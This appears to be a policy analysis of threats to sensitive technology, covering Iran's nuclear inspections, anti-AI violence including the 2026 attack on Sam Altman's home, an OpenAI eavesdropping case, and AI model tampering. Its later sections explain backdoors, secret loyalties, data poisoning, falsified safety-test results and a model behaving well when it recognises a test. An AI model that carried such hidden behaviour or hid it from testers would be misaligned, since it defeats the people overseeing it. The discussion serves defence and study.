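Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities to the IAEA, but by June 2026 inspectors could verify only what was happening at Bushehr. The agency told its board that it could not verify the size of Iran's uranium stock, the number of its centrifuges, or whether Iran had stopped enriching uranium. It also could not check whether Iran was separating plutonium from used fuel. In November it still could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards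 inspections*.

Satellite images only partly make up for missing inspections. They showed damage to buildings at Natanz in March 2026. In February, the agency had reported regular traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. Satellite images can show vehicles at the entrance, but not whether they are removing uranium. Iran refused the agency's request to inspect the tunnels, pointing out that they had been attacked.

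The attacks also prevented the first inspection of a fourth enrichment plant, which Iran had declared at Isfahan shortly before the June war. The agency cancelled its visit in June 2025. A year later it still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it had ever contained nuclear material.

Even if inspectors return, they will find it hard to account for all the uranium enriched to 60%. If they found 400 kg instead of 440.9 kg, the missing 40.9 kg might be under rubble, might have leaked from a broken container or might be in a secret plant. Before the attacks, a shortfall of that size would have been a clear sign of diversion. Now Iran could say that the bombing caused it, and that might be true.

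The bombing did much more damage to the plants than Stuxnet did, but it left outsiders knowing much less about the material that matters most. Stuxnet left inspection intact, so outsiders could watch the plant recover and use figures to debate how long the worm had delayed it.

### Why Iran keeps inspectors out

Iran blames the attackers for the disruption. Its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, argued in November 2026 that holding Iran responsible punishes the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by the Iranian state outlet Press TV. JNS's *Iran* reported that Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear organisation, said the agency could not demand access unless it first condemned the strikes. The deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, set other conditions for access to the damaged sites, namely a permanent end to the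 war and the fulfilment of Iran's demands.

The Western governments reply that the IAEA sees no technical obstacle to visiting the bombed sites and that its inspectors are ready to go. The agency accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation, but says Iran cannot suspend its obligations under any circumstances.

Iran has reason to fear another attack, since its enemies bombed its nuclear sites in two successive years. If it still has the uranium enriched to 60%, telling inspectors where the material is could help an attacker find it. But that risk explains Iran's secrecy about the stockpile much better than its refusal to let inspectors into undamaged facilities. The locations of those facilities were already known, and inspectors had visited most of them only months earlier, so keeping inspectors out adds little protection, though it gives Iran something to trade in negotiations.

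On 9 September 2026, the IAEA board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The vote was 23 to 3 with eight abstentions, and Iran rejected its legal basis, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). Formally, the referral concerned Iran's failure to cooperate over old uranium traces at undeclared sites, a dispute that began years before the bombing. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) considered new penalties unlikely because Russia and China, which voted against the resolution, can veto them.

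In October, Grossi repeated his request to the Security Council for immediate access, as Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports. By November he was proposing gradual, technical steps instead. The agency had already suggested one such step before the February attacks, offering to examine the design of the new Isfahan plant at an office in Tehran instead of at the site. Inspectors would learn what to look for later without Iran first having to open a possible target, though the review would not locate any uranium.

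Iran's parliament may instead move to leave the NPT. Kayhan reported in November that members had registered an urgent bill for automatic withdrawal. Registering a bill doesn't mean it will pass, and Iranian politicians have threatened to leave the treaty before. But Iran's safeguards agreement depends on its membership, so withdrawal would remove the legal duty that inspectors now rely on for access.

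## The 2026 attacks on OpenAI and its chief executive

The best-known attack on an AI company so far involved a firebomb and a jug of kerosene. Prosecutors say one man was responsible, whereas the nuclear sites in Iraq and Iran were bombed by governments with air forces. At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw the firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and set fire to an outside gate. Less than an hour later, a man tried to break into the company's headquarters, about three miles away, and threatened to burn it down. Neither incident hurt anyone.

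Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at the headquarters. He has pleaded not guilty, so his part in both incidents remains an allegation.

### What prosecutors allege

Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) describes a federal criminal complaint that provides much of the public evidence. Security cameras at the house filmed a person in a dark hooded top throwing the firebomb, and cameras at the headquarters filmed someone hitting glass doors with a chair. Investigators say both people were Moreno-Gama. Guards at the headquarters reported that he said he had come to burn down the building and kill anyone inside. Police say they recovered incendiary devices, kerosene, a lighter and a document from him.

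The document is the main evidence of motive. The complaint says the document opposed AI and the executives of AI companies, and warned of "our impending extinction". Officials say it also threatened Altman. *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine *Exame*, adds that the document called for killing AI companies' chief executives and investors, and listed names and addresses. Prosecutors allege that Moreno-Gama wrote that he had to set an example if he was going to urge others to kill.

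If he did write this, he wanted executives and investors to feel threatened and sympathisers to copy him. That would make the attack terrorism as well as attempted murder. Such an attack would also be harder to deter by denial, because a firebomb that burns only a gate can still attract attention. Lubrano places the attack in the old tradition of "propaganda of the deed", in which people use violence to set an example.

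Police have also considered whether he had help. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) draws on records that the San Francisco Chronicle had obtained, which showed that police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to request a late checkout. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, since a friend who knew nothing of any plan could have made it.

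The records also describe a gun that a housekeeper found in his hotel room two days after the attack. Prosecutors could cite the gun as evidence that he was dangerous, though the defence could reply that a man set on killing would not have left it behind.

The reported damage, to a gate and some glass doors, was too small to slow OpenAI's research. Even Altman's death might not have slowed it for long, because the staff, computers and model weights would have remained. Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing while assassins were killing its nuclear scientists, and a chief executive does less of the research than those scientists did. The attack also put other people at risk. Prosecutors name a security guard at the house as the second intended victim, and the first person injured by the parcel bombs in Mexico was also a guard.

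### The charges and his mental health

California prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for the guard. Brooke Jenkins, the San Francisco district attorney, said the state charges carry penalties from 19 years to life in prison. Federal prosecutors also charged him with possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10 years, and damaging property with explosives, which carries up to 20. Federal law treats some firebombs as firearms, so the firearm charge does not necessarily refer to a gun. ABC Color's *Joven acusado de intentar matar al director de OpenAI, Sam Altman* (2026) reports that he faces about a dozen state charges and pleaded not guilty on 5 May.

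The US attorney, Craig Missakian, said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism, although neither federal charge requires proof of a terrorist motive. The label could still affect the sentence if the defendant is convicted. In Marie Mason's case, a terrorism finding greatly raised the suggested sentence for a fire that hurt nobody.

The prosecution and defense disagree mainly about intent. In WOKV's *Attorney for suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home* (2026), public defender Diamond Ward called the case a "property crime, at best" and accused prosecutors of exploiting a vulnerable young man's illness to win a billionaire's support. Jenkins replied that the suspect had targeted Altman and that she would bring the same case whoever the victim was.

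Ward can point to the limited damage. KTVU's *Man accused of Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman held* reports that she said there appeared to be some damage to a gate. But attempted murder depends on what the attacker meant to do, so the document and the alleged threat at the headquarters are stronger evidence for the prosecution than the small fire is for the defence. They do not prove that he meant to kill anyone at the house, because a man who talks of killing people in an office may still have thrown a firebomb at a gate to frighten the family behind it. In mid-April, officials had not said whether Altman was at home.

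Ward said from the start that her client had been in a mental health crisis. His parents said he had never harmed anyone, his problems were recent, and they had been trying to get him effective treatment. Ward also said he is autistic, which does not by itself explain violence. By July, she was describing his condition during the attack as acute psychosis and saying he was receiving treatment.

In California, a judge can suspend the prosecution of some defendants with mental illness while they receive treatment, which is known as diversion. Maxwell reported in June that the defence was seeking this in the state case. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), the court heard on 8 July that Moreno-Gama had a qualifying diagnosis, but his lawyers said after the hearing that they were not pursuing diversion for now. Diversion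 in the state court would not end the federal case.

The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether the evidence justified a trial. In late October, Exame still described Moreno-Gama as a defendant who had pleaded not guilty to the state and federal charges, and mentioned no trial or verdict.

A person can have both psychosis and a political motive. Illness may lead someone to act on a common belief in a way that healthy people who share it never would. If that happened here, the threat of a long prison term was unlikely to deter him, because someone in acute psychosis may not consider the penalty at all. Earlier treatment might have done more, although his parents' statement suggests that it was hard to find.

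### What PauseAI knew about him

The campaign group PauseAI, whose head condemned the attack, said that Moreno-Gama had no role in the organisation. He had joined its forum on the chat platform Discord about two years earlier and had posted about 34 messages. PauseAI said that none explicitly called for violence, though one was flagged as "ambiguous". Three days after the attack, Discord announced that it had banned him for his behaviour outside the platform.

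The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026), a briefing by a security research organisation, says he had joined the group and posted regularly. But he posted 34 messages in two years, or about one every three weeks. His membership of the forum is also weak evidence that it influenced him, since he may have joined because he was already afraid of AI.

According to Lubrano, he spoke more openly in a podcast interview months before the attack, suggesting "Luigi'ing" chief executives. The word refers to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors charged with killing the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in December 2024. PauseAI's moderators could have acted on the remark only if someone had told them about it.

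Even a moderator who saw every message would have had a hard choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forum has 10,000 members, one of whom will commit an attack. If the moderator picks out the 1% with the most worrying messages, and the attacker happens to be among them, the other 99 people on the list are harmless. Banning all 100 would not stop the attacker and might remove him from the only place where anyone was likely to argue with him. Talking to members privately would do less harm, and the moderator could go to the police if one of them named a target or described a plan.

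### Does talk of extinction encourage violence?

Technology leaders in Washington and Silicon Valley quickly blamed anti-AI rhetoric for the attack on Altman's home and for a shooting in Indianapolis four days earlier, according to Political Bytes' *Tensions over AI reach new high after violent attacks* (2026). Groups that oppose AI condemned the violence, denied encouraging it and blamed the industry's own rhetoric. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, which warns of extreme risks from AI, said that violence and intimidation "have no place in the conversation about the future of AI".

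The inequality from the start shows why the worry is reasonable. In the earlier example, an attack with a gain of 100 had an expected cost of 30. Someone who believes he could save humanity might put the gain at a million instead. A 1 in 10,000 chance of success would then be worth 100, so the attack would look worthwhile to him even though it would almost certainly fail.

Moreno-Gama's history, as the Soufan Center reconstructs it, fits this account. His online activity suggests that he moved from an interest in AI safety to a fear of extinction and finally to praise for martyrdom. But analysts looked into his history only because police had arrested him for an attack, so his case doesn't show how many other people became interested in AI safety, came to fear extinction and never considered hurting anyone.

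The calculation also leaves out the harm an attack can do to its own cause. Suppose killing an executive has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a disaster and an equal chance of causing one, perhaps by letting a less careful company take the lead. The expected gain is then zero, however terrible the disaster would be. Believing that extinction is coming is therefore not enough to justify violence, because the argument also requires that the attack make extinction less likely.

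Fear of extinction is also not necessary for violence. The gunman in Indianapolis left a note objecting to data centres, and the European anarchists who claimed responsibility for recent arsons wrote about war and surveillance. Those grievances would have remained even if no one had mentioned extinction in public debate.

Silence would also do harm if the warnings are correct, because governments and companies are unlikely to guard against a danger that nobody describes. Altman did not ask for silence. In a blog post hours after the attack, he called fear about AI "justified" and asked people to calm both their language and their tactics. He also published a photograph of his husband and their toddler, hoping it would dissuade the next attacker. Security guards cannot provide this form of deterrence, which makes an attacker think about whom he would hurt.

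On this evidence, talk of extinction can give someone already close to violence a reason to act, but one defendant's case is not enough to tell how often that happens. It is sensible to distinguish describing a danger from presenting particular people as fair targets. That AI could kill everyone is a claim others can test and dispute, unlike a suggestion that someone should shoot chief executives. A group that tolerates such suggestions can't reasonably blame its opponents' rhetoric. Organisations that warn of extinction can also explain to their members why violence would not achieve what an attacker wants, which may persuade a frightened person better than condemnation.

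### Other attacks on research, power supplies and local politics

Several other attacks on technology took place within a few months of the attack on Altman's home. The table draws mainly on Lubrano's list of incidents.

| Date | Place | Target | Who claimed it or stands accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Meudon, France | Building site of an AI campus at a data centre | Anarchist cell |
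| January 2026 | Berlin | Power cables | Vulkangruppe, an anarchist network |
| 6 April 2026 | Indianapolis | City councillor's home | Nobody identified |
| 7 April 2026 | Pisa, Italy | Building site of a university technology centre | Anarchist cell |
| 7 April 2026 | Near Bourges, France | Electrical facilities that supply arms factories | Anarchist cell |
| 10 April 2026 | San Francisco | Altman's home and OpenAI's headquarters | Moreno-Gama, who has pleaded not guilty |

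Only the attacks in Meudon, Pisa and San Francisco targeted places or people that develop technology. The Meudon campus is meant to supply electricity and cooling for AI training, so the fire there hit supporting equipment rather than a laboratory. Both European sites were still under construction, so fires could delay their opening but could not interrupt an experiment or disable a working safeguard. The vandalism at the Mila institute in Montreal in September 2026 came closer to working researchers, though it only damaged the building.

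The anarchists' stated reasons also differed from those prosecutors attribute to Moreno-Gama. The cell in Meudon accused the data centre's owner, Equinix, of complicity in mass surveillance and in the war in Gaza. Those in Pisa complained that technology and research serve warfare. Better safety testing of AI models might reassure someone who fears extinction, but it would not reassure someone who objects to an army using a model even when the model works as intended.

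Attacks on the power supply mostly harm people unconnected to AI. The Vulkangruppe said it wanted to disrupt the fossil-fuel industry and energy-intensive AI data centres, but its fire in Berlin cut off 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses. In Grenoble in 2022, anarchists targeted two electronics companies and left thousands of people without electricity. In 2025, an arson attack on pylons supplying the Adlershof technology park near Berlin cut off tens of thousands of households for days. These attacks can work as sabotage, because research at such a park may also stop when the power does, but a hospital patient or shopkeeper on the same cable may have less backup power than the target.

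The Indianapolis shooting concerned a local rezoning decision. Shortly before 1 a.m., someone fired 13 shots at the door of Ron Gibson, a city councillor, while he and his eight-year-old son were asleep. The gunman left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Five days earlier, a city commission had approved rezoning land in Gibson's district for a $500 million data centre, which he publicly supported. Residents had objected to pollution and to the data centre's use of water and electricity. Police described the shooting as targeted but had made no arrest by the time of a study in October.

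Neighbours would have the same complaints about water whether a data centre trained AI, stored photographs or processed bank payments, so the shooting should not be treated as an attack on safeguarded research. It still matters to AI companies, because they cannot build data centres without the consent of officials like Gibson, who had far less protection than the head of a large company. Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty similarly moved from targeting the laboratory to targeting the weaker firms that the laboratory depended on, though nobody has shown that the gunman had any such strategy.

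### Is a new terrorist cause emerging?

*Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026) is a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank. According to Exame's summary, it concludes that opposition to AI could become a new motive for terrorism in the United States, but that the attacks so far do not amount to a wave of terrorism. CSIS bases this on the attacks in Indianapolis and San Francisco. It found no deaths, no connection between the attackers, no organisation directing them and no sign that independent attackers were influencing one another.

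CSIS also finds mixed precedents in history. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in the nineteenth century to defend their jobs and pay, while the anti-nuclear movements of the Cold War stayed mostly peaceful. In South Africa, members of the African National Congress took up sabotage in 1961, after the government banned the organisation and they concluded that peaceful politics could not work. CSIS expects people to be less tempted by violence while they can object through elections, protests and political parties.

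That argument is persuasive for most opponents of AI, who can still win. But people who have lost a vote may feel that the process is closed even when it is still open. The shots in Indianapolis were fired five days after residents lost a vote.

Lubrano is more worried. He too rejects the idea of a co-ordinated international campaign, but he sees scattered attackers converging on similar targets and expects the violence to escalate. He cites the attacks in Europe and America, anarchists' claims of responsibility for them, and a case in Rome, where police arrested a 26-year-old in April on suspicion of preparing terrorist acts inspired by Kaczynski. The suspect allegedly ran an Instagram account with more than 200,000 followers. Those followers may not agree with the account, but an audience of that size makes a call to violence more likely to reach someone who will act on it.

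Much of the disagreement arises because CSIS and Lubrano count different attacks. Exame reports that CSIS defines terrorism as violence by non-state actors who intend to kill and to advance a political aim by intimidating a wider audience. This definition excludes a fire at an empty building site. CSIS is also writing about the United States, while most of Lubrano's recent cases are European. A rise in European arson could therefore support Lubrano's view without contradicting that of CSIS.

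Lubrano and the Soufan Center also seem to differ on imitation. Lubrano thinks that Mangione influenced Moreno-Gama and that the attack on Altman could inspire others. But Mangione's alleged victim ran a health insurer, so his case does not show one anti-AI attacker copying another. The Soufan Center found some online support for the attacker after the firebombing, but much less than for Mangione.

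In a study of the social causes of such violence, published in CTC Sentinel and summarised by the Soufan Center, Yannick Veilleux-Lepage argues that AI is spreading through society very fast and creates an "accountability gap". So many people contribute to an AI system's decisions that a person it harms cannot tell who was responsible. People may then direct their anger at someone visible, such as a famous executive or the councillor who voted for a data centre.

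He also suggests that attackers will turn to local officials as executives improve their security. The Soufan Center's survey of online posts gives this some support. Physical sabotage of data centres was the most common threat, but some of the most menacing language concerned local decisions to build them. The order of events in April fits less well, because the shots at Gibson's home came four days before the attack on Altman's. Executives may have tightened their security after the UnitedHealthcare killing in 2024, but nothing suggests that the gunman in Indianapolis first considered attacking an executive.

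The accountability gap may explain people's anger better than it explains who attacks. Millions of people live with the same technology, and hundreds of local groups in 42 American states were opposing data centres by the end of 2025, yet CSIS found only two attacks that met its definition. The difference between those attackers and everyone else is probably personal, and a theory about society as a whole cannot explain it. The theory is more useful for slower forms of prevention. If companies and public bodies named someone who could explain and correct an AI system's decision, a person harmed by it would have somewhere to complain.

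### Why nobody can measure the trend

Lubrano's claim of escalation is hard to test because there is no dedicated database of anti-technology attacks. Several incidents in one week of April could be part of a trend, or a coincidence that journalists noticed because one target was famous. Lubrano wants researchers to reclassify older cases in existing records.

General terrorism figures are a poor substitute for figures on attacks against technology. Left-wing and anarchist groups carried out or attempted 46% of terrorist attacks in Europe in 2023, 26% in 2024 and 36% in 2025, according to figures Lubrano cites from Europol, the EU's police agency. The share did not rise steadily, but it can change because jihadists or the far right became more or less active, and many of these attacks may have had nothing to do with technology.

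A new database would need rules for cases with mixed or unclear motives. According to Exame, people in the United States had destroyed more than 240 licence-plate cameras made by Flock Safety by early September 2026. The cameras use AI, but a vandal may object only to surveillance. White supremacists in Michigan and Texas have combined opposition to data centres with antisemitic slogans. Their opposition could be sincere or a way to find recruits. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* points out that a person who attacks a data centre may have no clear ideology, only anger over a planning decision or a lost job.

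An alleged plot from the summer of 2026 shows how much such rules would matter. The FBI said it had stopped a plan to attack a martial-arts event in front of the White House with explosive drones. Abrams includes the case in her account of rising anti-technology violence because a court document alleges that one suspect had been in contact with an anti-government group that complained, among other things, about data centres' water use. The event had no connection with AI, and the complaint was the group's. Including or excluding the plot could reverse a researcher's conclusion about whether violence against technology had grown that year.

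## Insiders, intruders and tampering at AI companies

On 13 October 2026 the US government announced a charge against Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer. It accuses him of hiding an audio recorder in a conference room at the company's San Francisco offices. Unlike the man accused of attacking OpenAI's headquarters in April, who had tried to break in, Alfozan had worked for the company since July 2025 and could walk past the guards. He has pleaded not guilty.

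The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises the criminal complaint. On about 30 September, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in a room where executives often discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with government. The company determined that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Alfozan, the accused engineer, had no authority to use the room, but security cameras had filmed him near it on several dates. Federal agents arrested him on 9 October. He is charged with intercepting private conversations or attempting to, not with espionage or theft. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* gives the maximum penalty as five years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

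The evidence about who planted the recorder is partly circumstantial. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026), the room had no camera in late September. OpenAI then added one, which allegedly filmed Alfozan looking behind the television in early October. According to the complaint, someone also used an account associated with his wife to ask a chatbot about making and hiding a recorder. OpenAI called the device sophisticated, while the complaint describes a model that Amazon listed for $24. Both descriptions may be fair, since cheap hardware can run carefully written software. The price suggests that equipment costs will not deter anyone who already works in the building.

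Prosecutors' account changed within about a week in November. They first told the court that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. On 23 November they said they had found hundreds of audio files on his computer, including dozens of conversations at OpenAI throughout September, many of which might contain trade secrets. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) adds that they found a photograph of a confidential partnership document on his phone.

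Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused bail in October because he thought Alfozan might flee. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that prosecutors had pointed to Alfozan's frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. On 24 November Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond, saying there was "no spy story" in the case for now. The trial is due to begin on 20 January, though the defence plans to seek a delay.

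If the recordings are genuine, they strengthen the claim that Alfozan eavesdropped, but they don't establish whom he was doing it for. Prosecutors say he was often in touch with people affiliated with the Saudi government during the same weeks. His lawyer says he has no special or covert ties to that government and gave investigators access to his phone. Nobody has publicly shown that any government received any information from him.

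OpenAI believes someone installed the recorder on September 28. If prosecutors have the dates of the recordings right, somebody had already been recording conversations for weeks by other means, so the eavesdropping was not caught early even though this recorder was found after two days.

### From listening to sabotage

OpenAI said in October that it had "no indications" that the employee had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. It said this two weeks after finding the recorder, while the FBI was still investigating, so the finding could change. OpenAI did not mention training data or safety test results, which an insider could alter without stealing anything, though nobody has accused Alfozan of altering them.

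Eavesdropping and sabotage require much of the same access. An employee is already past the guards, has an account on the company's network and knows which colleagues run which systems. An engineer may also have permission to change code. Someone who wanted to damage a training run would need all of this, and recordings of executives' plans could help them decide what to damage and when. Whoever made Stuxnet must similarly have learned a lot about the equipment at Natanz before they could break it.

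But access is poor evidence of intent, because every engineer at an AI company has it. The people who can get near executives, for example by slipping into a meeting room, may also not be the people who can change a model.

Spying and sabotage also conflict. A spy does best when the company keeps producing secrets and suspects nothing, whereas damage invites an investigation that could expose the spy. Weeks of eavesdropping are therefore slight evidence against a plan to cause damage soon. Whoever sent the spy could still use the same person for sabotage later, so a company that discovers a spy should check what that person was able to change.

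That check can be a large job. Suppose an engineer made 2,000 changes to a company's code in 15 months. Reviewing each one for half an hour would take 1,000 hours, or about six months of one person's work. If the company has a complete record of who changed what, stored where the engineer could not edit it, the reviewer at least knows where to look. Otherwise, the company might have to examine everything the engineer could have reached.

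### Other intruders and one reported saboteur

Outsiders have also broken into AI companies' systems. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and taken details of its technology from staff discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. As with the alleged recordings, the breach exposed information, and the hacker apparently gained no control over the work.

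In April 2026, unauthorised users reportedly gained access through a contractor to Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access. Using a model is different from copying its weights or altering it, but the users still got past a safeguard meant to keep dangerous abilities away from people the developer has not approved. The case also suggests that insiders include contractors as well as employees, so background checks like those that American laboratories apply to people who handle anthrax would have to cover both.

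Neither case is publicly known to have involved sabotage, but a case at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, apparently did. ByteDance said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model in a research project. It also said that its commercial products were unaffected and that some reports had exaggerated the damage. This account comes from ByteDance itself, which had reason to play down the losses. The case still shows that an alleged saboteur can be as junior as an intern. AI agents, not people, carried out the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, so it does not belong with these cases.

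A single reported case is weak evidence that sabotage is rare, because companies have little reason to announce sabotage and may not notice it.

### Hidden behaviour and hidden allegiance

Someone may tamper with a model to make it worse or to make it useful to them. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, treats these as separate threats, called "model sabotage" and "model subversion" respectively. A subverted model keeps its abilities but uses some of them for the attacker.

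They describe three forms of subversion. The simplest is a political bias that appears in all of a model's answers, and ordinary testing has a good chance of finding it. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model meets a particular trigger, such as a phrase. A secret loyalty is a lasting hidden tendency to advance someone's interests, and it needs no trigger.

A coding model with a backdoor might write flawed software for one government department and sound software for nearly everyone else. A model with a secret loyalty to a foreign state might look for chances to help that state in any task, including in situations the attacker never foresaw. This makes a secret loyalty more dangerous than a backdoor, but also harder to create.

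Banerjee and Aarne think backdoors are already feasible, but that current models lack the awareness and independence to pursue a secret loyalty. They think future models may have both. Their judgement of current models could soon be out of date, because developers are trying to give models the ability to plan and act alone, which a secret loyalty would require.

Tampering can enter at several stages:

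- **Training data.** A model learns its behaviour from examples. If a few of them link an unusual phrase to an unwanted response, the model may learn that link along with everything else.
- **Code.** The programs that run the training decide which examples the model sees and which answers count as good. A change to them could teach it a different lesson from the one its developers intended.
- **Test results.** Here the model stays the same and the record changes. Suppose a model refuses only 700 of 1,000 dangerous requests, but someone alters the record to 990. The company may then release a model that it would otherwise have held back.

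Banerjee and Aarne regard training data as the main route and give the others lower priority. That ranking makes sense for outsiders, who can publish text but cannot edit a company's code. It could be different for an insider, because falsifying a test result may take less skill than poisoning data. However, a colleague who repeats the test would expose the falsified result.

Their best real example is from 2025. A security researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator placed text in public collections of code, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek used it in training its R1 model. According to Banerjee and Aarne, this let users get around the model's safety training. If so, one person weakened a safeguard without breaking into anything, recruiting anyone or visiting the company. This fits none of the three routes described at the start of this report, because DeepSeek collected the text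 itself. But their account relies on an article that Pliny co-wrote, and such claims build a person's reputation. Models also sometimes respond to tricks that nobody planted, so a successful bypass does not prove that the text caused it.

### Why tampering can outlast theft

A thief has to move something out of the company. Model weights are a large file, so copying them may leave a trace in the network's records, and the stolen model may later turn up in someone else's product. Many thefts probably still go unnoticed. But an owner who suspects one at least knows what was taken, and the original model works as it did before.

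A backdoor is harder to find in an AI model than in ordinary software. Programmers write a software program's instructions, so a reviewer can compare a suspicious file with the approved version. A model's weights are numbers produced by training, and no approved version exists to compare them with. If the training data was poisoned, a faithful copy of the weights also contains the backdoor, so restoring a backup does not remove it.

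The owner of a backdoored model also has no reason to look for the backdoor, because the model passes its tests and satisfies customers until someone uses the trigger. Banerjee and Aarne illustrate this with a fictional story set in 2028, in which Chinese intelligence corrupts an American coding model. The model adds security flaws to software, but few enough that the total stays within the normal range for AI-written code. The developer takes nine months to discover the tampering. By then nobody can tell sound code from corrupted code, and companies have to rewrite nearly everything the model produced.

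The story is deliberately extreme. It assumes that a handful of models write most American code and that attackers can time and target the flaws well. Its point about recovery is still convincing because it also applies on a smaller scale. If a tampered model wrote 10,000 programs and added a serious flaw to 1% of them, 100 would be dangerous, but engineers would have to review all 10,000 to find them.

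Banerjee and Aarne expect the simpler attack, making a model perform badly, to be relatively easy to detect because developers constantly measure performance. But poor performance is easier to detect than its cause, since ordinary mistakes can also make a training run disappointing. A team might spend months looking for its own error, much as engineers at Natanz may have searched for a fault in their centrifuges. The attacker would have delayed the team even if nobody ever discovered the sabotage.

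They also doubt that states would put much effort into this kind of sabotage at current levels of AI capability. They argue that the United States and China are not in an urgent race and that AI is not yet essential to weapons development, though they think it plausible that AI will become central to weapons and their development in the near future. American officials already talk as if the race were under way. When the Justice Department announced Alfozan's arrest, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, spoke of the need to win a "global super intelligence race". Such statements may be exaggerated, but a rival government that believes them has more reason to consider sabotage.

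### The study of 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions used poisoned training data to plant backdoors in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (also called weights). Banerjee and Aarne report that 250 malicious documents were enough at every size.

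Suppose a small model learns from 10 million documents and a large one from 200 million. The study suggests that 250 poisoned documents would be enough to compromise either model. If an attacker had to poison the same share of the data in both, the large model would require 5,000. If the study is right, collecting more data gives a developer no protection, though many people had expected it to dilute the poisoned documents.

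More data also makes the poisoned documents harder to find. Reviewers who read a random 1% of the 200 million documents, or 2 million, could expect to come across two or three of the 250 poisoned ones, and would still have to recognise them. Banerjee and Aarne also cite a study of 24 models by Bowen and colleagues, in which larger models learned malicious behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data faster than smaller ones did.

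Banerjee and Aarne infer that a small number of documents could poison a language model of any size, but the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters. The leading companies' models are probably much larger, and the trend may or may not hold for them. A simple response to a trigger is also much easier to teach than a lasting allegiance, so the result doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough to create a secret loyalty.

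The number also doesn't reflect how hard it is to get the documents into the training data. Developers discard much of what they collect, and an outsider usually cannot tell what they kept, so an attacker might have to publish far more than 250 documents to get 250 through. Later training, including safety training, might also weaken the backdoor. An insider who can add to the data directly mostly avoids the first of these obstacles, and could hide 250 documents among a day's ordinary work.

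### Four defences and their gaps

*AI Integrity* proposes four kinds of defence and considers all of them underdeveloped. They follow the stages of a model's development and use, from the computers that train it to the customers who use it.

Protecting the infrastructure comes first, which means controlling who can reach the systems that build and run a model, keeping logs that nobody can rewrite, and watching for insiders who misuse their access. These measures would help most against someone who wants to alter code, weights or test results. Requiring a second person to approve each important change works like the rule against working alone in a pathogen laboratory, and both rules can fail if two people conspire. Approval also depends on the second person reading carefully, and someone who reviews 50 routine changes a day may miss a harmful one.

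Pliny put his text where anyone could publish, so securing the company's computers would not have stopped him. Developers guard against this kind of poisoned data through data auditing, in which they filter what they collect and record where it came from. If the filters fail and someone later identifies a bad source, a good record lets the developer look up every model trained on it instead of suspecting them all.

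Data filters catch what their designers thought to look for, so they will miss poisoned text that looks harmless on its own. A document can also be poisoned even if the record of its origin is accurate. Neither a filter nor a record of origin will reveal a change that an insider makes after the data has passed inspection.

The third defence is to examine the finished model for tampering, however it got in. Testers can question the model and look for suspicious answers, or analyse its weights for patterns that suggest a hidden behaviour. Questioning should reveal a general bias, but it may miss a backdoor because the testers do not know the trigger. If the trigger were any sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 20,000, there would be 8 trillion possibilities, and trying them all at 1,000 tests a second would take about 250 years. Testers can search more efficiently, but finding nothing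 would still not prove that the model had not been tampered with.

Analysing a model's weights could reveal a backdoor without researchers having to guess its trigger. But they must know what a malicious pattern looks like. They can learn this from backdoors they plant themselves, though an attacker's may look different. A model with a secret loyalty might also behave well whenever it recognised a test, so tests could be least likely to reveal the most dangerous kind of tampering. An insider who can alter the test results could hide any tampering that the tests do detect.

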